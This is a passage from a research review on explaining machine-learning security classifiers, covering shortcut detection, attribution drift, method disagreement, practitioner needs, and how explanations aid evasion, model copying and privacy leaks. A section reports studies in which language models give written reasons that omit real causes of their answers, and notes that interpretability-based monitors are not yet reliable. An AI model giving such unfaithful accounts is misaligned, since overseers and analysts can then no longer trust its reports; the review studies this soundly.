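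They then explained both kinds of model with four attribution methods. The shortcut model's attributions highlighted the tag in hand X-rays that contained it. Their similarity to an ideal picture that highlights only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. But the sound model's attributions also resembled that picture, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though it ignored the tag, so a designer could reject a good model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

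Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' attributions on X-rays without the tag, since a designer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at those. They conclude that the attributions would not alert the designer. Their figures don't clearly support this, because the two models' attributions did differ for three of the four methods, with similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The similarity score can't show whether a person would recognise the difference as a sign of a shortcut.

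The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. One group saw attributions, another saw scores for how strongly a class depended on named concepts, a third saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

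| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw an explanation rated the shortcut model 3, compared with 4 for those who did not, so explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores rated it below the middle of the scale. Concept scores work only for concepts that somebody thought to include.

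Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain the information but people fail to see it. They also criticise the similarity scores. In their test on simple shapes, a picture of pure noise scored 0.965 for pointing at a known shortcut, almost as high as a perfect explanation.

Researchers replaced the human judge with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30, so guessing would be right half the time. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time when given integrated gradients. It did almost as well on images from unrelated classes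 that didn't contain the shortcut, where the researchers could see no obvious sign of one. On simpler flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time.

This shows that attributions can carry traces of a shortcut that people overlook, but the judge had learned from 140 labelled models, half of them with the shortcut it was meant to detect. A designer wouldn't have such a collection, and one who knew enough to build it could instead add the suspected signal to some test images and check whether the model's verdicts changed.

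Unsuspected shortcuts can be easier to notice in security data when the features have names. An expert can object to "source port" in an explanation, but a highlighted area of an X-ray has no label saying "blur". Raw bytes are more like X-rays in this respect. The VPN detector could use many bytes of the recording format, but the extracted tree included only three of them.

### Attributions that move while the verdict stays

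In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey tested whether small changes to an input can alter an explanation without altering the verdict. They trained a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, on four datasets: phishing web addresses, two collections of network traffic and one of encrypted traffic. Their attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the permitted change ε grows from 0 to this maximum:

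robustness index = (1/ε_max) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε

The results for XGBoost were very different under two attacks, ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates a gradient by nudging the features and measuring how the model's loss changes. XGBoost's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so most nudges have no effect and the estimated gradient is usually zero. Square Attack instead makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.

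| Data | Accuracy, no attack | Index under ZOO | Index under Square Attack | Stability index, XGBoost | Stability index, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| Encrypted traffic | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

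XGBoost's average accuracy on phishing addresses was worse than guessing under Square Attack, but a designer who tested it only with ZOO would think it was almost impossible to fool.

The last two columns measure the explanations under ZOO. For each permitted change ε, Rajhans and Khawarey calculated the drift D(ε), the average amount by which an input's SHAP values moved. The stability index is

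stability index = 1 − (1/ε_max) × ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

A low value means that a very small change moved the attributions nearly as far as they would ever move. XGBoost scored low on all four datasets, although ZOO hardly affected its classifications. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to change a classifier's output can still mislead an analyst who relies on the classifier's explanations.

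The index has a serious limit, which they acknowledge. Dividing by D(ε_max) removes the size of the drift and leaves only the shape of its curve. If drift grows linearly, the index is 0.5 however large the drift. The four invented models below show the effect.

| Drift at changes of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Stability index |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.17 |
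| 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.83 |

The fourth model gets the best score, even though its attributions end up a hundred times further away than those of the third model, which gets the worst score although its attributions barely move. The real study used ten levels of change. If drift reaches its maximum at the smallest level and never falls, the index is 1/18, or about 0.056, which is exactly what XGBoost scored on encrypted traffic. That score means the drift reached its maximum immediately, whether it was large or tiny.

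The raw drift of XGBoost and the random forest can't be compared directly, because the SHAP values for XGBoost were in log-odds and those for the forest in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in log-odds alters a probability by at most 0.025. Under Square Attack on encrypted traffic, XGBoost had the higher stability index (0.176 against 0.093) even though its average drift was about ten times that of the forest. Under ZOO, the forest was steadier in all five repeated runs on UNSW-NB15 but in only three of five on NF-ToN-IoT.

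Some drift in explanations is correct. Suppose XGBoost gives a web address a score of 3, of which 2 comes from its length and 1 from its number of dots. A small change moves each feature past a threshold, and the contributions become 1 and 2. The score and verdict stay the same, but the number of dots is now the main reason, and an accurate explanation has to show that. The study used a version of SHAP that calculates exact values for trees, so the drift it found came from the models, not from errors in the explanations. An analyst would still see a different top reason for nearly the same address. Measuring how often the few highest-ranked features change would be more useful, but the stability index doesn't capture this.

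### Methods that disagree

SHAP and LIME explained some of the botnet detector's classifications differently. Warnecke and colleagues found wider disagreement when they compared six methods on the four security systems they had rebuilt. For one piece of code with a buffer overflow, integrated gradients gave most weight to a call that fills memory, while LIME gave most weight to a call that copies it and treated the memory-filling call as evidence against a flaw. On VulDeePecker, every method picked a different top ten features.

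They therefore proposed criteria for choosing between methods. Of the six, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (designed for security) rely on random changes to the input. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need access to the network's weights. LRP passes the score back through the network layer by layer while keeping its total constant.

| Criterion | Requirement | What the tests showed |
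|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | The score falls quickly when the top features are absent | Integrated gradients did best, then LRP |
| Sparsity | Few features get high scores | For one malicious app, LRP picked out 14 features and LEMNA 2,048 |
| Completeness | Every input gets a usable explanation | The three random methods sometimes gave empty ones |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same top features | Average overlap was 28% to 35% for the random methods and 100% for the others |
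| Efficiency | Explanations don't hold up an analyst's work | Average time ran from 5 milliseconds (gradient) to 3 minutes (LEMNA) |

Empty explanations were common for harmless Android apps. In the Drebin data, few features make an app look malicious and many make it look harmless, so switching off some of a harmless app's features almost never changes the verdict. A method that relies on such changes then has nothing to explain and gives every feature a score of zero. This affected more than 65% of all the apps in the data. None of the six explanation methods tested met the robustness criterion, because people can manipulate the explanations.

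Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for designers who have the network's weights. However, their accuracy test sets features to zero, which can produce impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. Attribution methods usually ignore the rules that network data obey when they alter an input. For example, a connection that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags, and the longest packet can't be shorter than the average one.

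Two detectors can give the same verdict on all possible traffic but differ on impossible connections that combine the UDP protocol with TCP flags. LIME might explain these detectors differently because it queries them on such connections. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a method queries detectors only on possible inputs.

One study built rule-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP) and tested them with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost on each of four intrusion datasets. In 6 of the 12 combinations, ordinary LIME gave the same top features every time. The rule-aware version's average overlap in those six was only 0.575, so ordinary LIME's perfect repeatability depended on how it had chosen its altered inputs.

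Another test replaced the top features with their average values and checked whether higher-ranked features had a larger effect on the score. The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons between the two versions of LIME, including all four for neural networks. For those networks, the order of the methods also changed:

| Method | Correlation, ordinary version | Correlation, rule-aware version |
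|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Three of the four methods scored lower when they followed the rules. That doesn't prove the rule-aware explanations are worse, because the test itself can break the rules. For example, the average of a column that records whether a connection uses TCP might be 0.7, a value no connection can have. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not separate the effect of following the rules from that of drawing samples differently, or measure how often the ordinary methods queried the model on impossible traffic.

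Agreement between explanation methods was low throughout. On one neural network, the LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of −0.137, so features that LIME ranked highly tended, if anything, to rank low in SHAP. The average correlation was 0.366 among rule-aware combinations of model and method and 0.217 among ordinary ones. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two methods can agree because they use the same baseline.

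A designer can partly get around this disagreement by treating an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it on the model, as Jacobs and colleagues did when they altered the bytes identified by Trustee. An analyst with a queue of alerts has no time for such tests and usually sees the output of whichever method the vendor chose.

### What practitioners want to know

Explanations might also fail because the people who receive them need something else. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, including analysts, engineers, developers, researchers and seven managers.

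Most participants found machine-learning tools hard to use, and 13 described such problems. But the main reason they gave for not adopting a tool was that it made too many mistakes, especially false alarms. Only four mentioned resistance to attack as a factor in choosing tools. Several also doubted that older systems based on written rules are always easier to understand. One manager said that analysts who can't interpret an alert look for the person who wrote the rule.

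The interviewers then showed the participants examples of explanations and asked whether these would help. Of the 18, 15 liked highlighted features, 16 liked a list of similar past cases, 16 liked the object's history and 14 liked a confidence score. Two thought that none of these would be enough. Ten wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them so they could understand the attack.

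The fourth premise depends on the first purpose. One developer described the process this premise assumes, in which a security expert looks at the highlighted features and tells the machine-learning expert that the network is learning the wrong thing. Analysts who respond to alerts need more than highlighted features. The same manager compared an alert from a learned model to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Participants wanted to know who was attacking, whether a similar attack had happened before and which addresses to block, none of which a list of influential features shows directly.

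They also worried that a convincing but wrong explanation could make a real attack look like a false alarm, leading an analyst to dismiss it. Even a good explanation adds to what an analyst has to read. One participant suggested that tools should warn users that the reasoning may be wrong.

The participants gave opinions about examples, and the study did not test whether explanations made anyone's decisions faster or better. Mink and colleagues don't claim that their 18 participants represent the profession, and they recruited nobody in mainland China or the European Economic Area. The interviews suggest that researchers have built explanations mostly for people who debug models, while many users want an account of the incident. Some participants asked for tools they could question in ordinary language.

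### Reasons written by language models

Language models can now write out reasons for a verdict. A reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict, but a reason can be true of a file or message without being faithful. Suppose a model flags every email that mentions a bank, and for one of them it writes that the link doesn't match the sender's domain. The mismatch is real, but the model would have flagged the email without it, so an analyst who trusted the reason would misjudge which messages the model flags.

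Most tests on security tasks measure whether the reasons a model gives are true. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a language model detects malware by comparing a program's code with that of known samples. The researchers divided 500 of its explanations into 2,148 claims, and another language model judged that the evidence fully supported 91.1% of them. An experienced reverse engineer who checked 200 claims mostly agreed with that judge. The researchers call this faithfulness, but it shows only that the claims fit the code, not that they determined the verdict. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), explanations scored between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5 for matching the known attack, depending on the task. That test covered only cases in which the model had correctly found malicious activity.

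A model can give a false explanation for a correct verdict. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) reports that explanations were largely accurate, but it describes two errors. In one case, the model correctly flagged a page as malicious but called it possible phishing, when the page was trying to install software on the visitor's computer. In another, the model wrote that a page asked for credit card details when the page did not.

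Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing something, such as the input, and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one such test, which adds a misleading hint to the input. If the hint changes the answer but the written explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a real cause. According to *MARS* (2026), a study of malware analysis, Turpin and colleagues found such omissions, and Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model relies on its written reasoning varies by model and task.

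*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a way to check a detector's explanations that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound. After the model gives its verdict, a second prompt makes it copy out the parts of the input that support the verdict. The researchers then run the detector on those parts alone, to see whether they are enough for the same verdict, and on the input without them, to see whether the verdict needed them. The model also has to propose one edit that should reverse the verdict, which the researchers can test too.

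Evidence on phishing is limited. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) used SHAP to compare the words that influenced a model's verdict with the words that influenced its explanation. Models whose explanations closely matched their verdicts often recognised phishing poorly, while the explanations of a more accurate model, Wizard 7B, matched its verdicts less well. The test used only 40 emails, and the weaknesses of SHAP also apply to its results.

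*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites the argument that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to any record of how it reached that answer. If so, the explanation may be inaccurate. The paper adds that the same model can give a different answer and explanation each time it runs, so a single test is weak evidence.

The MARS system avoids part of the problem by calculating the score outside the language model. The model lists claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule turns them into the score. The explanation therefore describes the last step exactly, as it does in Drebin, and an analyst can recalculate the score. The claims may still be wrong, and the analyst can't see why the model made them.

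Researchers can also read a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own explanation. Anthropic's interpretability team has had some success with tools that translate this activity into text, and the company already bases some of its monitors on them. The team says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

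## What explanations and disclosure give to attackers

A misleading explanation harms the analyst who trusts it. The worry with an accurate explanation is that attackers will read it too. If they do, the remedy in the fourth premise has a drawback.

Explaining a model doesn't change its weights, so the smallest input change that flips a verdict stays the same. An explanation can only affect how much work an attacker needs to find that change. The risk therefore depends on what the defender discloses and to whom, rather than on how opaque the model is.

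### Reasons, models and defences

A defender can disclose the reasons for a single verdict, such as a list of suspicious features beside an alert. A defender can also reveal only that the model has a defence such as adversarial training. Publishing the model itself reveals the most, because anyone can then calculate any verdict.

Explanations of a linear model's decisions gradually reveal the model itself. Drebin's explanations list its weights, so someone who collects explanations for many different apps also collects the weights. Attributions for a neural network usually reveal less, because they describe its behaviour around one input.

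Explanations can help an attacker choose what to change. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* that advocates of more readable classifiers should weigh readability against this added vulnerability. How much the vulnerability matters depends on what the attacker could have learned without explanations. Lowd and Meek's spammers needed to add far fewer words once they could send test messages, even though they learned only whether the filter had blocked each one.

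### Knowing that a model is defended

The most careful measurement of how much disclosure helps attackers concerns the yes-or-no question. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies attackers who can neither see an image classifier nor send it test pictures. Such attackers alter a picture to fool their own model, built for the same task, and hope that the picture also fools the real one.

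Researchers ran nine published attacks on 181 image models, using 18 as stand-ins and the rest as targets. The table gives the average share of pictures that the targets misclassified. The defended stand-in is the one with median robustness.

| Pictures | Target model | No attack | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
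| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attacks worked better when the attacker's stand-in model matched the target in being defended or undefended. On ImageNet, however, the two weakest attacks worked better with an undefended stand-in, even against defended models. The robustness of a defended stand-in made little difference, so an attacker gains from knowing whether a model is defended but little from knowing how well.

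Earlier benchmarks tested defences only with attacks built on undefended stand-in models. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack using an undefended stand-in raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended stand-in raised it by 17.2. Designers who relied on those benchmarks overestimated their defences, whether or not they kept the defences secret.

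### A game of matching

The defender may benefit from being hard to predict if attackers do better by matching the defender. The table gives invented success rates for an attack.

| | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defended stand-in | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the defender has to disclose whether the model is defended, the attacker will choose the attack that matches. Attacks then succeed 60% of the time against an undefended model and 40% of the time against a defended one, so the defender defends the model.

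Suppose instead that the choice is secret. A defender who always defends is predictable, so the attacker will build attacks on a defended stand-in. An undefended model would do better against those attacks, because only 10% would succeed. But if the defender switched to undefended models, the attacker would switch to an undefended stand-in. Neither side has a single best choice, so each does best by choosing at random with the right odds.

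The defender's odds are right when the attacker gains nothing by preferring one stand-in. If q is the share of the time that the model is undefended, this requires

0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.1q + 0.4(1 − q)

which gives q = 2/7. Attacks then succeed 0.2 + 0.4 × 2/7 ≈ 31% of the time with either stand-in. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an undefended stand-in 3/7 of the time. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. A game in which one side moves first and the other sees the move is a Stackelberg game. Here, having to move first costs the defender about nine percentage points.

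Fenaux and colleagues used measured error rates to compare the two games for each attack on each image dataset. Disclosure did much less harm than in the invented example. It raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. An attacker who could also pick the best of the nine attacks gained nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

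### When disclosure costs nothing

Disclosure does not help the attacker when the defender would make the same choice every time. Suppose attacks built on the defended stand-in fooled the undefended model 45% of the time instead of 10%. Defending would then reduce the success rate of attacks built on either stand-in, from 60% to 20% for the undefended one and from 45% to 40% for the defended one. The defender would always defend, the attacker would expect this and use the defended stand-in, and 40% of attacks would succeed with or without an announcement.

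One of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, produced almost this pattern on CIFAR-10. When the attacker's stand-in model was defended, undefended models misclassified 29.8% of pictures and defended models 29.5%, so defending was always better and disclosure did not help the attacker. On ImageNet, undefended models misclassified 34.8% and defended models 36.4%. The best strategy there was to keep the choice secret and leave the model undefended 21.5% of the time, which lowered the misclassification rate by 0.34 percentage points.

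Much of this benefit has little to do with attacks. Fenaux and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a success for the attacker, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, and undefended models make fewer such mistakes. If only the errors that the attacks add are counted, defending is better against both stand-ins in seven of the 11 cases, and disclosure no longer harms the defender in those cases.

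Announcing the odds also does not hurt the defender in this kind of game. If the defender in the first example announces that 2/7 of its models are undefended, but not which ones, attacks still succeed 31% of the time with either stand-in. Fenaux and colleagues did not allow such announcements, because their open defender has to commit to a single choice. More generally, a leader who commits to the best odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves (Shah, *CSC304 L6*).

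Physical security already relies on this idea. Korzhyk et al., in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, discuss software used at Los Angeles airport and by the US Federal Air Marshals. The defenders commit to a random schedule and assume that adversaries will observe it. Korzhyk et al. prove that, under a natural restriction, the best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when adversaries can't observe it. Many of their results fail, however, when an attacker can hit several targets, as malware authors usually can.

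### From pictures to malware verdicts

The game doesn't depend on images, so the reasoning about when disclosure matters should also apply to malware. The study's measurements probably don't carry over, partly because altered malware must still run. The study also gives attackers only one attempt, which Fenaux and colleagues justify by arguing that defenders can keep their models secret and limit queries. A detector that runs on customers' own devices, as Drebin does on phones, can't rely on secrecy or query limits, and an attacker who can test malware on the detector itself has little use for a stand-in model.

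The study did not test explanations. An explanation of a malware verdict contains much more information than a yes or no about a defence, but it does not necessarily do more harm, because information helps an attacker only if it leads to a better choice. The author of malware that sends premium-rate text messages gains little from learning that the permission to send them raised the alarm, because the malware needs that permission. An explanation would help the attacker much more if it showed that the verdict depended on something incidental, as MalConv's did on file headers. The same explanation would show the designer what to repair, so it matters who sees it first.

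The game also leaves out the benefits of disclosure. It counts only successful attacks, so it gives no value to an explanation that saves an analyst an hour or exposes a shortcut the model has learned.

### Privacy leaks through explanations

Besides evading a model, attackers may want to use explanations to extract confidential information. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of such attacks. Thirteen concern copying a model, nine concern working out whether a record was in the training data, and four concern reconstructing a private input or a hidden attribute of it, with one study counted in two groups.

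Milli and colleagues copied a network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Copying matters for security because a copy is a much better stand-in for the original than a model trained separately. Kuppa and Le-Khac found that explanations also made copies of security classifiers more accurate.

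The evidence on training data is more mixed. One attack used the distance between an input and the nearest input with a different verdict. It did better than chance on one dataset and hardly better than chance in several other settings. Another attack was strong, but a version without explanations also beat older methods by a wide margin. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leak that an explanation causes as the difference it makes to the same attacker:

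Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

An explanation's contribution to an attack is the increase in the attacker's success when the explanation is added to the model's ordinary output, with the attack method, the attacker's prior knowledge and the number of queries unchanged. In an experiment on brain recordings, the accuracy of guesses about who was in the training data rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also received counterfactuals (altered inputs with a different verdict). If nothing else changed, the counterfactuals contributed 19 percentage points. Many studies change the attack method when they add the explanation, so their figures overstate the explanation's contribution.

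Reconstruction is easiest to see in a linear model. In the phishing filter, misleading links contributed +3 to the score and have a weight of 1.5, so the message contained two of them. Anyone who has the explanation and the weights can recover the value of every feature with a non-zero weight. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values allow exact reconstruction for linear regression, while for other models the reconstruction is approximate. Explanations can leak data about people who are not in the training data. A security team should therefore protect the explanation of a verdict on an email almost as carefully as the email.

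Oksuz and colleagues list five ways in which an attacker can obtain an explanation:

- The service returns it with the verdict.
- The attacker computes one from the model's outputs or from a copy of the model.
- Someone shares, leaks or steals a report made for another person.
- An insider has access to the model or its training.
- The defender publishes a simple model that imitates the original.

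No defence covers all five, so a defender has to decide which information needs protection before choosing a method. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one training record, doesn't protect the input being explained or stop attackers from copying the model. Adding noise only to the model's confidence scores did little to weaken attacks that used explanations. In one study, clipping, masking and adding noise to the explanations reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. But in another study, slightly distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of a copied model by at most 0.65 points.

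### One more output to protect

Attackers can learn from a system's explanations and also target them. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, reviewed work on post-hoc explanations under attack, excluding models that are interpretable by themselves. They found few defences designed for explanations, and they noted that researchers used "robustness" for different requirements.

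One common requirement is that similar inputs with the same verdict should get similar explanations:

if d(x, x′) ≤ δ and F(x) = F(x′), then d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε

Here F is the verdict, h is the explanation, d measures distance, and δ and ε are fixed limits. This requirement helps against an attacker who wants to change the reasons an analyst sees without changing the verdict, but not against one who changes both. A defender could drop the condition that the verdicts match, so that explanations stay similar even when the verdict flips, but that suits an attacker who wants to flip the verdict without visibly changing the reasons. Requiring explanations to change whenever the verdict flips would help an attacker who wants to change both. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that requirements suited to different attackers can conflict, so a defender has to decide which attackers to expect.

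They also point out that explanations give outsiders more to examine. A regulator might use them to check whether a system is fair, and someone else might use them to infer what kind of network it uses. Two years later, Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, proposed training methods that make explanations harder to manipulate, but warned that people can still forge attributions.

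### If the secret gets out

One argument against relying on secrecy is that determined attackers will discover the secret. The German security researchers who apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI advise defenders to assume they will. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), a study of network intrusion, similarly notes that what attackers know varies with their reconnaissance and the defender's discipline, and that insiders or leaks can reveal the defence completely.

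The invented game shows how much a leak matters. Suppose the defender leaves the model undefended 2/7 of the time, and the attacker always finds out which choice the defender has made. Attacks then succeed 0.6 × 2/7 + 0.4 × 5/7 ≈ 46% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a defender who always defends and announces it. If the attacker finds out with probability r, the success rate is

0.46r + 0.31(1 − r)

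which stays below 40% as long as r is less than 0.6. Secrecy therefore helps a defender who can usually keep the secret and hurts one who wrongly expects to. If r is above 0.6, the best strategy is always to defend, and there is no longer anything to hide.

Withholding explanations also gives limited protection, because attackers can compute their own. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who derived their own explanations gained part of the advantage that official ones gave. Turning off explanations makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness that the explanations would have shown.

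### Explanations for analysts only

Defenders can also explain verdicts to their own staff without explaining them to everyone. Nadeem and colleagues observe that users and attackers use explanations in much the same way but with opposite intentions, so defenders need to limit attackers' access to them. They criticise some security research for proposing explanations for users and designers that attackers could also see.

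Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, recommend deciding in advance who needs an explanation and in how much detail, then disclosing no more than that. Staff should see detailed explanations only if their role requires it, and digital signatures can show whether anyone has altered an explanation. Pachl and colleagues list many ways to misuse explanations but conclude that the benefits are too great to give up.

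Access to explanations is easiest to restrict when they are meant for designers. Researchers used Trustee to repair their password-guessing detectors before anyone had deployed them, and that kind of work requires no disclosure to outsiders. Explanations given to analysts are harder to protect because analysts handle many reports and may forward them to customers or suppliers. Insiders also have legitimate access, and role-based rules don't stop them from misusing it.

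The restriction works least well when the person affected by a verdict is outside the organisation. Drebin explains its alerts to the phone's owner, who could be anyone. Honest developers need to know why a store rejected their app, and companies need to know why their invoices keep landing in spam folders. The store and the mail provider often can't distinguish them from attackers asking the same question. They can give a general reason, such as a permission the app doesn't seem to need, and leave the detailed scores to the employee who reviews the appeal. The developer then learns less than from a full explanation, and the quality of the decision depends on the reviewer.
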